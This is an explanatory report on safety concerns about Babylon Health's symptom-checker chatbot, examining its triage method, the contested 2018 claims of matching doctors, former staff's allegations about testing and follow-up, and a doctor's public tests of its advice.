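# Reporting on clinicians' and former staff's safety concerns at Babylon Health before its collapse

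## Babylon's symptom checker and how it was tested

Babylon Health was a London company that sold doctors' appointments by phone and video and built a chatbot to advise people about their symptoms. Ali Parsa, a former investment banker who had run the hospital operator Circle, founded it in 2013. In November 2017 the company launched GP at Hand, an app-based general practice free to NHS patients. The practice had over 100,000 registered patients by August 2021. Babylon raised $550 million in August 2019 at a valuation of more than $2 billion, and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of $4.2 billion. In 2023 the US business filed for bankruptcy and eMed bought the British business.

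Most of the argument about Babylon concerns its symptom-checker chatbot. From 2018, journalists reported complaints from current and former staff, and from outside doctors, that Babylon had released the software without adequate testing and had exaggerated its abilities. Babylon denied this. The company also published tests of its own, with figures that outsiders could examine.

The symptom checker listed possible causes of a user's symptoms and performed triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, such as telling someone with a heart attack to rest at home. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than needed, which uses up ambulances and appointments. Babylon's pitch to the NHS emphasised avoiding over-triage. According to a slide in Babylon Health's *GP at hand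 London launch*, 40% of chatbot conversations ended in advice to self-manage, compared with 14% for the NHS 111 telephone helpline. Such advice saves NHS resources only if it is right, since wrongly telling a patient to self-manage is under-triage.

### From chest pain to advice

According to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, a user with chest pain began by typing a short phrase into the app or website, and the software matched the phrase to a symptom it covered. By February 2022, the user instead searched for one main symptom and picked it from a list, according to Babylon Health's manual, *Symptom Checker (‘Triage’)* (2022). Babylon said in a statement carried by Medical Brief that "variable outcomes are still possible if a different symptom is selected."

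The software then asked follow-up questions using a probabilistic graphical model, a network that links diseases, symptoms and risk factors by probabilities. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the company's main paper, describes how the model was built. Medical experts decided which diseases, symptoms and risk factors to link. Epidemiological data, where they existed, supplied the background frequency of each disease, and several experts estimated how often a disease causes a given symptom. The software updated the probabilities after each answer, such as whether the pain spread to the arm or whether the user smoked, and chose the next question based on how much it would help confirm or rule out the remaining possible diseases.

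At the end of the symptom check, the user saw a list of possible causes. A disease appeared on the list only if it passed a threshold based on both its probability and its severity.

The advice was one of six: call an ambulance, go to A&E, see a GP within six hours, see a GP within a week, go to a pharmacy, or look after yourself. A later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, gives the rule for choosing. For each possible piece of advice the software computed

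total cost = sum over diseases of (probability of the disease × harm if the user has it and follows this advice) + a fixed cost for the advice itself

and it recommended the advice with the lowest total. The fixed cost was higher for urgent advice, to discourage over-triage. Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that staying at home with a heart attack counts as a harm of 100, that the other possible causes do no harm at home, and that an ambulance removes the harm but has a fixed cost of 3. If the model puts a heart attack at 4%, self-care scores 4 and the ambulance scores 3, so the user hears "call an ambulance". At 2%, self-care scores 2 and wins. A small error in the probability, or a slightly higher price on needless ambulances, is enough to flip the advice.

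As a backstop, certain combinations of "red-flag" symptoms triggered a fixed piece of advice whatever the probabilities were. A user who reported chest pain as part of such a combination should have triggered one of these rules, and David Watkins, an NHS consultant, later tested cases of this kind. In its 2022 manual, Babylon also told people not to use the software at all for symptoms of a heart attack, including severe chest pain. That warning is sensible, but to follow it users must first judge whether their pain is serious, and many people open a symptom checker because they can't tell. This description of the technology is Babylon's; former staff gave their own account after the company collapsed.

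### Class I status

Babylon did not need anyone's approval to offer its symptom checker to patients. It registered the software with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category. In April 2018 the Glasgow GP McCartney reported the MHRA's account of this process in *AI in medicine must be rigorously tested*. The agency said that the maker registers the device and certifies for itself that it meets the rules, and that the MHRA records the type of device but does not assess or approve it. The agency also said it would ask Babylon to stop describing the app as "certified as a medical device with the MHRA".

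No other regulator filled the gap. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, had inspected Babylon, but McCartney found nothing in its report about whether the app was reliable. The General Medical Council regulates doctors rather than devices. Babylon's small print said the app did not give medical advice or a diagnosis, even though, as McCartney pointed out, it was serving as a way into NHS care. In 2018, outsiders had little evidence of how well the app worked beyond what Babylon chose to publish. By 2022 the software carried a European mark in a higher-risk class, IIb.

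### The claim of 27 June 2018

By then, Babylon had been comparing its software favourably with clinicians for two years. According to Digital Health's *Babylon Health launches new AI triage tool* (2016), Parsa called the company's first triage tool "superior" at its launch and said it had given correct advice in 90.2% of 102 test scenarios, against 77.5% for junior doctors and 73.5% for nurses.

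On 27 June 2018, Babylon held a live-streamed event at the Royal College of Physicians in London. It announced that its software could give health advice "on-par with practising clinicians", a claim carried in Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*. The widely repeated figure was 81%, the software's score on diagnostic questions of the kind set in the MRCGP, the final test for trainee GPs. ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'* compared this with 72% for "real-life doctors". The 72% was the average pass mark over five years, the score a trainee needed to qualify, rather than the average doctor's score. A score of 81% would therefore be a pass, but would not show that the software did better than a typical candidate.

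The paper behind the event had not been peer reviewed. It reports a role play with seven doctors, a set of exam questions and a set of published cases. Razzaki and colleagues state in a footnote that Babylon had not yet released the model they tested, so the results did not come from the software patients were using that June.

Two days after the event, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics in Sydney, posted a point-by-point critique. In November 2018, he and two other specialists in health informatics, Hamish Fraser and David Wong, argued in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to *The Lancet*, that the study did not support the claim. Fraser and Wong had helped Wired UK test several symptom checkers in 2017, and Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses.

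### Seven doctors and a hundred invented patients

For the main test, doctors outside the company wrote 100 clinical vignettes, or invented patient cases. Each described one condition that the software already covered, so there were no skin conditions, pregnancies or children. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. Each "patient" consulted the software and up to four locum GPs separately. The software assessed all 100 cases, and each doctor assessed between 47 and 78.

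Razzaki and colleagues then measured how often the right disease appeared on the list of possible causes (recall), and what share of the listed diseases were right (precision). For triage, an emergency doctor, Benjamin White, set a minimum and maximum acceptable urgency for each case. Advice at or above his minimum counted as safe, and advice within his range counted as appropriate. The acknowledgements list White among the people who helped create the cases, so he was not a disinterested judge of them.

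| | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Average without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

The last column follows up an objection from Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*. One participant, Doctor B, found the right disease only 64.1% of the time and also saw more cases than any other doctor. Without Doctor B, the doctors score higher than the software on every diagnostic measure, though the gap in precision is trivial. The objection weakens the triage result much less, and the software still leads on safety. Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, answered that all the doctors were registered and saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B the software performed about as well as Doctors A and D. That is fair, but matching the weaker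 doctors in a group of six is a smaller claim than the one Babylon made in June.

The triage figures imply that the software under-triaged 3 cases in 100 and over-triaged 7, while the doctors under-triaged about 7 and over-triaged fewer than 3. This is the paper's best result for Babylon, but it depends a good deal on White's judgement. When three of Babylon's own GPs set the acceptable ranges instead, the software's safety score fell from 97% to 90%, 81% and 90%. The doctors' scores also fell, and stayed below the software's.

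White and two in-house GPs also rated the lists of causes without knowing who had produced them, and here the software did worse. White found 83% of its lists acceptable, against an average of 90% for the doctors. One in-house GP accepted 52% against 84%, and the other 53% against 71%. The in-house GPs' ratings improved markedly when Babylon retuned the software to give shorter lists.

The critics also complained that Babylon had run no statistical tests, so nobody could tell which differences were due to chance. Johri more or less conceded this, saying the aim was an initial comparison "through statistical summaries rather than detailed statistical analysis". The lack of tests matters most for the safety figure, because 3 failures in 100 cases are compatible with a true under-triage rate from under 1% to more than 8%.

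### The exam questions and the published cases

Postelnicu reported in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* that Babylon used publicly available preparation material because the Royal College of General Practitioners does not release past papers. On 15 questions from the written paper, the software received all the information at once, and its top three suggestions included the right condition 13 times (86.7%). On 36 cases from the clinical skills exam, it received the main complaint and then only the answers to its questions, and it succeeded 27 times (75%).

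The 81% figure does not appear in the paper. It may come from the simple average of those two percentages, which is 80.8%; pooling all 51 questions gives 78%. The software got credit if the correct answer was anywhere in its top three. Coiera assumed that human candidates had to name one, in which case the scores are not comparable. Razzaki and colleagues warned that the result did not show that the software could pass the whole exam. Baker and colleagues left the exam test out of the 2020 version.

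The published cases came from a 2015 audit of symptom checkers led by Hannah Semigran, which used 45 vignettes. Babylon used 30 of them. Its researchers dropped the cases that the software did not cover, and they describe no blinding for that step. The software put the right condition first in 70% of cases and in its top three in 96.7%, compared with 75.3% and 90.3% for three doctors. Coiera objected that Babylon could leave out cases its software was bound to fail, while the doctors could not do the same. Johri replied that Semigran's team had also tested each symptom checker only on relevant cases. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison with other software, but not of the comparison with doctors, who have to deal with whoever comes in.

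### Who typed in the symptoms

GPs played all the patients in the role play. Razzaki and colleagues chose them over actors so that the "patients" would interpret the vignettes accurately, though this made the test less realistic. Using GPs is probably the test's most serious weakness, because the software was meant for the public, and a doctor knows which details matter and what to call them. Coiera suspected that whoever entered the answers sometimes supplied clinical judgement that was then credited to the software.

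A recent randomised study suggests that the effect can be very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose chatbots, not Babylon. The chatbots identified relevant conditions in 95% of cases when given the full scenarios, while members of the public using them did so in about 34%.

Fraser, Coiera and Wong praised Babylon for publishing a fairly detailed description of its system. But they concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the software could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and that it might do "significantly worse" (quoted in Digital Health, *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’*, 2018).

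Medical bodies had objected months earlier. Martin Marshall, vice chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, said the day after the event that "no app or algorithm will be able to do what a GP does". His objection was about the whole of a GP's job and would have applied whatever the software had scored. The British Medical Association also questioned the claims, as did the Royal College of Physicians, which had hosted the event and helped with the study.

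Babylon told Undark that the study was a "preliminary piece of work" with a "small sample of doctors" and that some media outlets might have misinterpreted the claim. It added, "we stand by our original science and results". Johri said in November that the company had never meant to claim that its software could do better than doctors in natural settings.

In the paper, Razzaki and colleagues called for larger studies in real patients, but Babylon's publicity was much less cautious. In its statement to the GP magazine Pulse in the summer of 2018, Babylon said its results showed that anyone, anywhere, could have advice "on-par with top-rated practising clinicians". In the notes, it added that the software was 98% accurate on the conditions most common in primary care, while clinicians ranged from 52% to 99%. Those figures come from reweighting the 100 vignettes by how common each disease is,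 and the researchers warned that the reweighted results were highly sensitive to a few cases. The doctor who scored 52% had scored 81% before the reweighting and had missed one very common disease.

Babylon also told Pulse that a more extensive, peer-reviewed study would follow later in 2018. The peer-reviewed paper by Baker and colleagues came out in November 2020 and reported the same June 2018 role play. The role play involved no real patients, so it could not track what happened to users after the software advised them.

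## The Forbes investigation of December 2018

On 17 December 2018, *Forbes* published "This Health Startup Won Big Government Deals—But Inside, Doctors Flagged Problems", by Parmy Olson. The article was based partly on interviews with Babylon staff, who were better placed than any outside critic to know how the company tested its software and whether anyone checked what happened to the people it advised.

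Olson spoke to current and former Babylon staff and to doctors outside the company. According to extracts from her article in *How to Check the Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (2019), a letter in the journal *Applied Clinical Informatics*, her sources had "broad concerns" that Babylon had "rushed to deploy software that has not been carefully vetted" and had exaggerated how well it worked. Olson wrote that Babylon presented itself as a healthcare company but seemed to operate like a Silicon Valley start-up, focused on "building fast and getting things out the door". Undark reported that Babylon objected strongly.

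### What anonymity costs

The staff are anonymous in the extracts, and the most specific accusation comes from someone Olson calls "a former staffer". Employees who criticise a company in the press have an obvious reason to ask for anonymity, and Undark reported that Babylon had tried to silence critics through legal action. One former employee, the radiologist Hugh Harvey, criticised the technology under his own name, but he spoke to MedCity News after the company had collapsed.

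Anonymity still makes the claims harder to weigh. A reader can't tell whether the former staffer worked on the symptom checker, left before the June 2018 version, or parted from Babylon on bad terms. The outside doctors could judge the app's advice but would not normally have seen how the company tested it.

How much the source's identity matters depends on the allegation. Anyone can check a charge of exaggeration against Babylon's public statements, so it hardly matters who made it. The claim that Babylon had no way of learning what happened to users requires inside knowledge, but Babylon could have refuted it by describing any such system it had. "Rushed" is a judgement, so here readers would most want to know who made it and by what standard.

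### Testing before release

When accused of poor vetting, Babylon said its software "goes through many, many rounds of clinicians rigorously testing the product" before release.

There is evidence that clinicians, including some from outside the company, tested Babylon's software. In 2017 the NHS piloted four online triage tools as possible digital versions of its 111 helpline, with Babylon's running in North Central London from the end of January. NHS England's *NHS111 Online Evaluation* (2017) describes a test in which senior clinicians tried all four tools and answered questions about their clinical accuracy. Agreement was 84% for Babylon's tool (32 responses), compared with 95% for Expert 24, a commercial rival (43 responses), and 59% for the NHS's own Pathways tool (41 responses). Babylon's figure implies about five disagreements, and the evaluation does not record whether any of them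 would have put a patient at risk.

In its reply, Babylon described how much testing it did but gave no standard the software had to meet. Testing protects patients if someone decides in advance which errors will block a release, and then holds the release when those errors appear. Babylon did not say how many cases the clinicians tried, how many the software failed, or whether a worried clinician could stop a launch. A company can also rush through many rounds of testing, so the reply does not refute the charge of haste.

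Software also changes after testing. David Wong, one of the critics who wrote to *The Lancet*, told Undark that companies can launch such tools and "change them very quickly". A good result in early 2017 is therefore weak evidence about the version in use at the end of 2018, unless Babylon repeated the tests after each important change.

*How to Check the Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Solutions* is harsher. It quotes a description of how developers release an app, try it out on live users and improve it as they go, followed by a medical colleague's verdict that "this is human experimentation and reckless". But the colleague was reacting to a general description of the software industry and gives no sign of having seen Babylon's process. The letter also suggests that the "many rounds" defence conflicts with the *Lancet* critique. That seems too strong, because Fraser, Coiera and Wong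 had criticised one published study, and a company can publish a weak study while testing its product carefully in private, though nobody outside Babylon could tell whether it had done so.

### Finding out what happened to users

Former staff told *Forbes* that one of the biggest flaws in Babylon's approach was the lack of real-life clinical assessment and follow-up. One former staffer said "there was no system in place to find out" whether people who used the chatbot ever went to an emergency department or, if they saw a doctor, what the diagnosis was.

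Babylon's statement about rounds of testing does not answer the former employee's claim. Clinicians who try out software before release can find errors in the cases they think to try. Outcome follow-up, finding out what happened to users after the software advised them, can also find errors in cases nobody thought of, including those where a user misunderstood a question. A company could test thoroughly and still neglect follow-up, so Babylon and its former employee could both have been telling the truth.

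Follow-up matters most for under-triage, when the software wrongly tells someone to rest at home. That person may get worse and call an ambulance, and Babylon may never hear about it. If the software wrongly sends someone to A&E, a doctor there will probably notice.

Babylon's own evaluation of the London pilot concluded that all 74 of its referrals to urgent or emergency care were appropriate, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review by Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019). This is some evidence against over-triage, and it shows that the company had examined at least some real cases. But it does not show whether the software missed emergencies, because a user whose heart attack went undetected would not have been referred and so would not be among the 74.

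*Forbes*, as quoted in Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Is Babylon Health the next Theranos?*, reported Babylon's reply that the GP at Hand app follows up with users by messaging them 24 hours after they use the chatbot. One user said the message asks about further symptoms.

If so, "no system" was an overstatement by December 2018, at least for GP at Hand patients, although the former staffer may have left before the messages began. Such a message could help a patient who is getting worse, but it is much less useful for measuring how often the software is wrong. That requires users to reply, and someone to compare their answers with the original advice and find out what a doctor later diagnosed. People in hospital are probably among the least likely to reply. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's editor asked where the research on this follow-up was, and Babylon's reply mentioned none.

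Users also may not have done as the software advised. In the NHS evaluation, users in the London pilot were asked what they intended to do next. Most said they would follow the advice, but those who received an urgent or emergency recommendation said they would ask a GP instead.

The NHS 111 telephone helpline gives some indication of how much follow-up was reasonable to expect. It routinely surveyed callers, and NHS England's *NHS 111 Minimum Data Set, England, November 2018* (2018) gives results from 15,378 responses over six months. A week after the call, the problem had improved or gone away for 78% of those who answered the question, and 88% had followed all the advice. The survey was weak evidence of safety, though, because callers who had come to serious harm may well not have filled in the form.

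*Emergency Department (ED) attendance following Pathways NHS111 calls England, 2018* used a better method, linking records of 111 calls that had a recorded NHS number to hospital records. This showed whether people advised to go to A&E had gone, and whether the hospital had admitted them. GP at Hand's patients were registered NHS patients, so similar tracing should have been possible in principle, though Babylon would have needed access to the hospital data.

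Those statistics, however, left out the NHS's own online 111 service. NHS England had declared the pilots safe in 2017, but acknowledged that it needed larger, linked data sets to understand their effect on the health system. The gap that former staff described at Babylon was common in the field. Chambers and colleagues found six studies that reported on the safety of symptom checkers. None identified a problem, but the reviewers warned that this was "no evidence of a detrimental impact" rather than evidence that there was none.

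### "When Babylon produces medical research"

Babylon came close to conceding the third charge, exaggeration. *Forbes* reported that the company admitted it had not produced medical research. Its chief medical officer said it would publish in a journal "when Babylon produces medical research".

The chief medical officer's answer is hard to reconcile with the paper Babylon had released in June to support its claim to match practising clinicians. Either that paper was medical research and the answer was wrong, or Babylon had made a striking medical claim without research behind it. The company had also not published the peer-reviewed study it had promised for 2018, with two weeks of the year left.

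On a more charitable reading, the chief medical officer used "medical research" to mean trials with patients. Keith Grimes, Babylon's clinical innovation director, drew roughly that distinction a year later, when he told Undark that the company had taken "important steps" to test the software but not yet "in the form of clinical trials". Saurabh Johri, the chief scientist, said Babylon would submit a trial protocol to a journal within several months. GP at Hand patients were already using the software. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford clinical researcher who co-wrote the June paper, called the paper "great for an internal validation study" but said she would never consider bringing the software into a medical practice on that evidence alone.

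The 40% self-management rate in Babylon's NHS pitch is a possible example of exaggeration that can be checked without anonymous sources. The same figure appears in the company's evaluation of the London pilot, but Chambers and colleagues point out that it included people who had only received information leaflets on self-care. Without them, Babylon's rate was 15.6%, almost the same as the 111 helpline's 14%. Babylon's estimate that each use of its app saved more than £10 compared with a 111 call also relied on the higher rate.

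The reviewers also found six studies of how accurately symptom checkers directed people to care. Of these, only Babylon's evaluations of its own product reported that an automated system clearly equalled or beat the alternative. The reviewers advised "particular caution" with reports that a company writes about its own system and publishes without independent review.

### Three in ten sent to hospital

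Telehealth and Telecare Aware's discussion of the *Forbes* article also reports that Babylon sent patients to the emergency department about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the NHS 111 line.

Official figures roughly confirm the 20% given for the helpline, though it is a little low. The helpline directed 21% of callers to A&E or the 999 ambulance service between February and June 2017. Over the year to September 2018 it sent ambulances to 13% and directed 9% to A&E, and in November 2018 the two shares totalled 23.6%. The real gap between Babylon and the helpline was therefore probably nearer seven or eight percentage points than ten. The 20% makes sense only as a total for ambulances and A&E, so the gap would be wider if Babylon's 30% left out ambulances.

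The 30% figure is harder to check because Telehealth and Telecare Aware gives no dates, number of users or software version for it. The same article also wrongly treats the 100 invented cases in Babylon's June tests as part of the GP exam. The figure seems inconsistent with the 2017 pilots as well. In user testing for the NHS evaluation, Babylon's tool was the only one of the four that gave less urgent advice than the telephone line. Babylon may have made the software more cautious after the pilots, or the two sources may have counted different things.

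If the 30% figure is right, it is surprisingly high. Most users of the online pilots were aged 18 to 35, and NHS England found that online users generally had less urgent problems than people who phoned, so one would expect an app to send fewer of them to hospital.

A high referral rate doesn't show that a symptom checker is cautious, or that the unnecessary hospital visits it causes make patients safer. In an invented example, 1,000 people use a symptom checker, 1,000 similar people phone a helpline, and 100 in each group have an emergency.

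| Invented figures | Symptom checker | Helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 80 | 90 |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 10 |
| Non-emergencies sent to emergency care | 220 | 110 |
| Total sent to emergency care | 300 | 200 |

The symptom checker sends 50% more people to emergency care and still misses twice as many emergencies, because it is worse at telling who needs that care. Its makers could catch more emergencies by making it more cautious, but it would then send even more healthy people to hospital. To reduce both kinds of error, they would have to improve how accurately it identifies what is wrong with people.

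So critics could complain about both needless A&E visits and missed emergencies without contradicting themselves, and Babylon could not have used its referral rate to prove safety. Only following up patients' outcomes, or something close to it, could supply real numbers for such a table.

Symptom checkers do seem to make both kinds of error. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, a later comparison of several systems, found that the tools suggested primary care for 80.8% of conditions that people could have managed themselves, but that their advice became less safe as conditions became more urgent.

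There is little evidence about Babylon in particular. *Virtual care*, a journal article about Canadian telemedicine, lists a reported concern that Babylon's software had recommended emergency care for conditions that people could manage in the community. Two months after the *Forbes* article, Which?'s *Can you trust AI symptom checkers* (2019) reported the opposite problem. The consumer organisation tried Babylon, a rival app called Ada and the NHS's online 111 service on two scenarios written by a GP, one of insomnia with an underlying mental health problem and one of flu symptoms that might have been meningitis. The NHS tool tended to be cautious, while Babylon and Ada tended to be less so and sometimes missed potentially significant warning signs. The test shows that the fault exists, but two scenarios are too few to show how common it is.

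### The Wired interviews and the response to Forbes

Undark reported in December 2019 that some former employees had also spoken to *Wired UK*. It said former employees gave both publications a similar picture of a company culture at odds with the slow, deliberate work that rigorous safety testing requires.

The *Wired UK* interviews slightly strengthen the charge of haste, since a second publication found former staff willing to make it. They would strengthen it more if they were clearly independent of the *Forbes* interviews, but Undark does not say whether the two publications spoke to different people. It also names none of the employees and describes no particular incident. The *Wired UK* interviews, as Undark describes them, add nothing on outcome follow-up or referral rates.

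The trade press took the *Forbes* article seriously. Telehealth and Telecare Aware compared Babylon in a headline to Theranos, the American blood-testing company whose technology never worked, but questioned whether the press was just making it look that way. The editor accepted that Babylon had improved and tested its chatbot over time, but thought the harder questions were what users did after getting advice and how the software balanced the probability of a disease against the danger of missing it. The editor called the chief medical officer's remark about research "a sad statement", given how badly the NHS needed help with triage.

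The letter *How to Check the Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Solutions* used Babylon as a case study for medical AI in general and compared it with IBM's Watson. According to the letter, IBM's team presented results at a 2016 conference in which Watson diagnosed more accurately than clinicians. Questions from the audience revealed that the clinicians were trainees, and that Watson got credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in its list of up to 50. The letter and the trade-press piece both relied on Olson's reporting for what Babylon's staff had said, so neither is a second source for it.

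A year later, doctors outside the company were still making the central complaint, that Babylon's product had not been properly tested. Margaret McCartney, the Glasgow GP, told Undark it was "staggering" that the NHS had commissioned Babylon without requiring it to test the product on real patients. Isaac Kohane, who researches biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, compared the approach to trying a new drug without testing it properly.

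## The BBC Newsnight report of February 2020 and Babylon's reply

David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, tested Babylon's chatbot for three years and posted the results on Twitter as @DrMurphy11. In February 2020 he gave up his anonymity, at a Royal Society of Medicine conference and on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. Unlike the former staff who spoke to *Forbes*, Watkins had no inside knowledge of Babylon, but he posted videos of the chatbot so people could see what it did.

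### Three years of complaints

Watkins first raised concerns in 2017, according to Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*. By May 2018 he thought the problems had become critical, because the chatbot was missing "red flag" symptoms, and he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators. He said nobody acknowledged the request. He contacted the MHRA again in February 2019 and got a reply that August.

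The Health Service Journal, a trade magazine for NHS managers, covered the safety concerns in June 2018, and the Financial Times followed in July. Medical Brief's *High-profile health app under scrutiny after 'serious failures' complaints* summarises the Financial Times article, which reported that the MHRA had questioned Babylon after a doctor complained that the app failed to identify symptoms of a heart attack or deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. The summary doesn't name the doctor, who was probably Watkins. Babylon said the MHRA had confirmed that the company was not under formal investigation. It also said the complainant had "potentially vested interests", which the doctor denied.

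The newspaper then tested the app itself, posing as a 66-year-old obese male smoker with sudden chest pain and heavy sweating. The chatbot suggested that nine in ten people with similar symptoms were likely to be having a panic attack, and it did not mention a heart attack. The NHS website's chest pain page advised people with those symptoms to call an ambulance. Even if the chatbot's figure was right, the tenth person might be having a heart attack and would most need that advice.

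In October 2018 the New Statesman (2018) quoted an anonymous hospital doctor who called the app "inadequately tested and overpromoted". The article later refers to "Murphy" without introducing him, so the doctor may well have been Watkins again. The doctor accepted that the risk had become low because Babylon now presented the chatbot as a more basic triage app. When the magazine entered the symptoms of a panic attack, the chatbot advised calling 999.

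Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, told the New Statesman that randomised trials were too slow for the software because the results would be out of date by the time they were published. He has a point, but Babylon could have checked a sample of real consultations every month without running a trial.

In February 2019 Watkins posted a test in which he played a 66-year-old woman whose only symptom was a painful breast lump. The chatbot listed osteoporosis among the most likely causes, according to LSE. Sharkey's *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised* quotes Babylon's explanation from the newspaper iNews, which was that statistical data had "correctly" picked out osteoporosis as the most likely problem needing attention. Osteoporosis is common in women of that age, but it does not cause breast lumps. The software seems to have given too much weight to how common the disease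 was and too little to the symptom. Babylon said it was considering whether to address the user's main complaint first.

Doctors inside the company had apparently found similar faults. Sharkey, citing *Forbes*, reports that medical staff checked the chatbot's 100 most frequent outcomes before launch and found that around 10–15% either missed warning signs of serious conditions such as cancer or sepsis, or were wrong. Babylon delayed the launch, which suggests that internal testing could hold up a release, but its doctors remained worried. Babylon called the assertions "defamatory".

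### The same symptoms in a man and a woman

In September 2019 Watkins twice entered the symptoms of a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, changing only the patient's sex. Undark reported that the chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman. For the man, it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. Sharkey, citing *The Times*, gives the patients' age as 60 and says the chatbot told the woman to contact her GP within six hours if the symptoms lasted.

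Heart attacks are less common in women of that age, so a model that works with probabilities should take sex into account and may reasonably give men and women different answers. But the woman's risk was not negligible, and the chatbot left heart problems off her list altogether. Sharkey cites British Heart Foundation research finding that women who have heart attacks are 50% more likely than men to get the wrong diagnosis. If Babylon's figures came partly from recorded diagnoses, they would have understated women's risk, and the chatbot could have repeated doctors' mistakes, though nobody outside the company could check this.

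Babylon was conciliatory this time, writing in a blog post, "We know that it looked bad. But we can explain it." It said the symptom checker was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario", and it admitted to having "plenty of work to do" on bias. The claim about worst-case scenarios is hard to reconcile with the company's 2018 paper, in which a disease's severity as well as its probability determined whether the user saw it. Ruling out the unlikely worst case is also a large part of the purpose of triage for chest pain.

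### The broadcast

*Newsnight* showed Watkins testing the chatbot by posing as an older male smoker with chest pain. MedCity News gives the patient's age as 67. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, or a sickle cell crisis, a painful complication of an inherited blood disorder. It advised him to see a GP within six hours, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*. Amitava Banerjee, a consultant cardiologist, confirmed on the programme that a heart attack was far more likely. If so, the advice dangerously understated the urgency. The Financial Times had publicised this type of case 19 months earlier.

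Keith Grimes defended the chatbot on Babylon's behalf in a live exchange with Watkins and the presenter, Emily Maitlis. "It's not giving out fake or false information," he said, adding that it gave patients safe information so that they could seek help at the right time. When Maitlis said that Babylon's founder was not a doctor, Grimes replied that more than 600 doctors worked for the company. His general defence is reasonable, but it does not explain why a 67-year-old smoker with chest pain should wait up to six hours.

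Maitlis also told Grimes that Hugh Harvey, Babylon's former head of regulatory affairs, had said nobody had assessed how well the app worked. Accounts differ on whether *Newsnight* interviewed Harvey. Telehealth and Telecare Aware, which gives the fullest account, reports that Maitlis cited his statement but does not mention him as a participant. The programme therefore probably did not interview him on air, though he may have given it the statement directly.

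Harvey's statement is too strong if taken literally, given the NHS evaluation of 2017 and Babylon's own 2018 study. If he meant that nobody had measured how the app performed with real patients, Grimes had already conceded nearly the same point to Undark. According to MedCity News, Harvey joined Babylon in late 2016 and stayed about a year, so he could not have known first-hand what the company did in 2018 or 2019.

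### "2,400 Twitter troll tests"

On 24 February 2020 Babylon issued a press release of more than 700 words about Watkins, saying he had "trolled us at every turn", spent hundreds of hours running 2,400 tests and posted over 6,000 "misleading attacks". According to *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’* in Becker's Hospital Review, Babylon said he had raised concerns about fewer than 100 of the tests. The company said a panel of senior clinicians had investigated each concern and found 20 "genuine errors", which it had fixed at once. It said nearly all the rest were misrepresentations or mistakes by Watkins.

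Babylon added that the chatbot met regulatory standards in five countries, that the NHS had validated it as safe, and that 85% of users gave it five stars. It said people had used its AI millions of times and "not one single patient" had reported harm. The company invited Watkins to publish all his data for any objective expert to assess.

Watkins called the figures "absolute nonsense". He told TechCrunch that he had completed perhaps 800 or 900 full run-throughs, many of them repeats to confirm a fault or see whether Babylon had fixed it, and that about a third had shown a problem. The two sides' numbers produce very different percentages:

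| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors out of 2,400 tests | 0.8% | Errors Babylon accepted, per test on its count |
| 20 errors out of about 850 run-throughs | 2.4% | Errors Babylon accepted, per complete test on Watkins's count |
| 20 errors out of 100 concerns | 20% | Share of Watkins's concerns that Babylon accepted |
| About 280 problems out of 850 run-throughs | 33% | Watkins's own estimate |

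Babylon put the number of concerns at "fewer than 100", so the share it accepted was somewhat above 20%. Watkins's figure of one third implies far more problems than the concerns Babylon counted. Part of the gap may be due to him meeting the same fault several times, but neither side published enough detail to show whether it was.

None of these percentages is an error rate for real patients. Watkins told Pulse that he entered red-flag presentations and common complaints such as colds, chest pain and breathlessness. If he picked cases that he expected the chatbot to fail, his results would look worse than ordinary use. But each time he re-ran a case after a repair, he added to the 2,400 tests without covering a new case, which made Babylon's percentage look better. Babylon's clinicians also decided which errors were genuine, and the company did not confirm to MedCity News which ones it had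 fixed. In a statement to Lovett, quoted in *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*, Babylon called the tests "theoretical data" when defending its decision to publish a user's activity.

Even if the 0.8% error rate did apply to patients, it would not be reassuring. Babylon had told Undark that people had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times, so that rate would mean about 14,000 wrong answers, not all of them trivial.

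The count of 20 is more useful than any of the percentages. Babylon accepted that software already in public use contained 20 genuine errors, which it had missed or left in place through many rounds of testing. Each was a fault in the program, so it could affect anyone who entered similar symptoms. One well-chosen invented case is enough to show that a fault exists, but measuring how often patients encounter it would require taking a random sample of real consultations and establishing what was wrong with each person.

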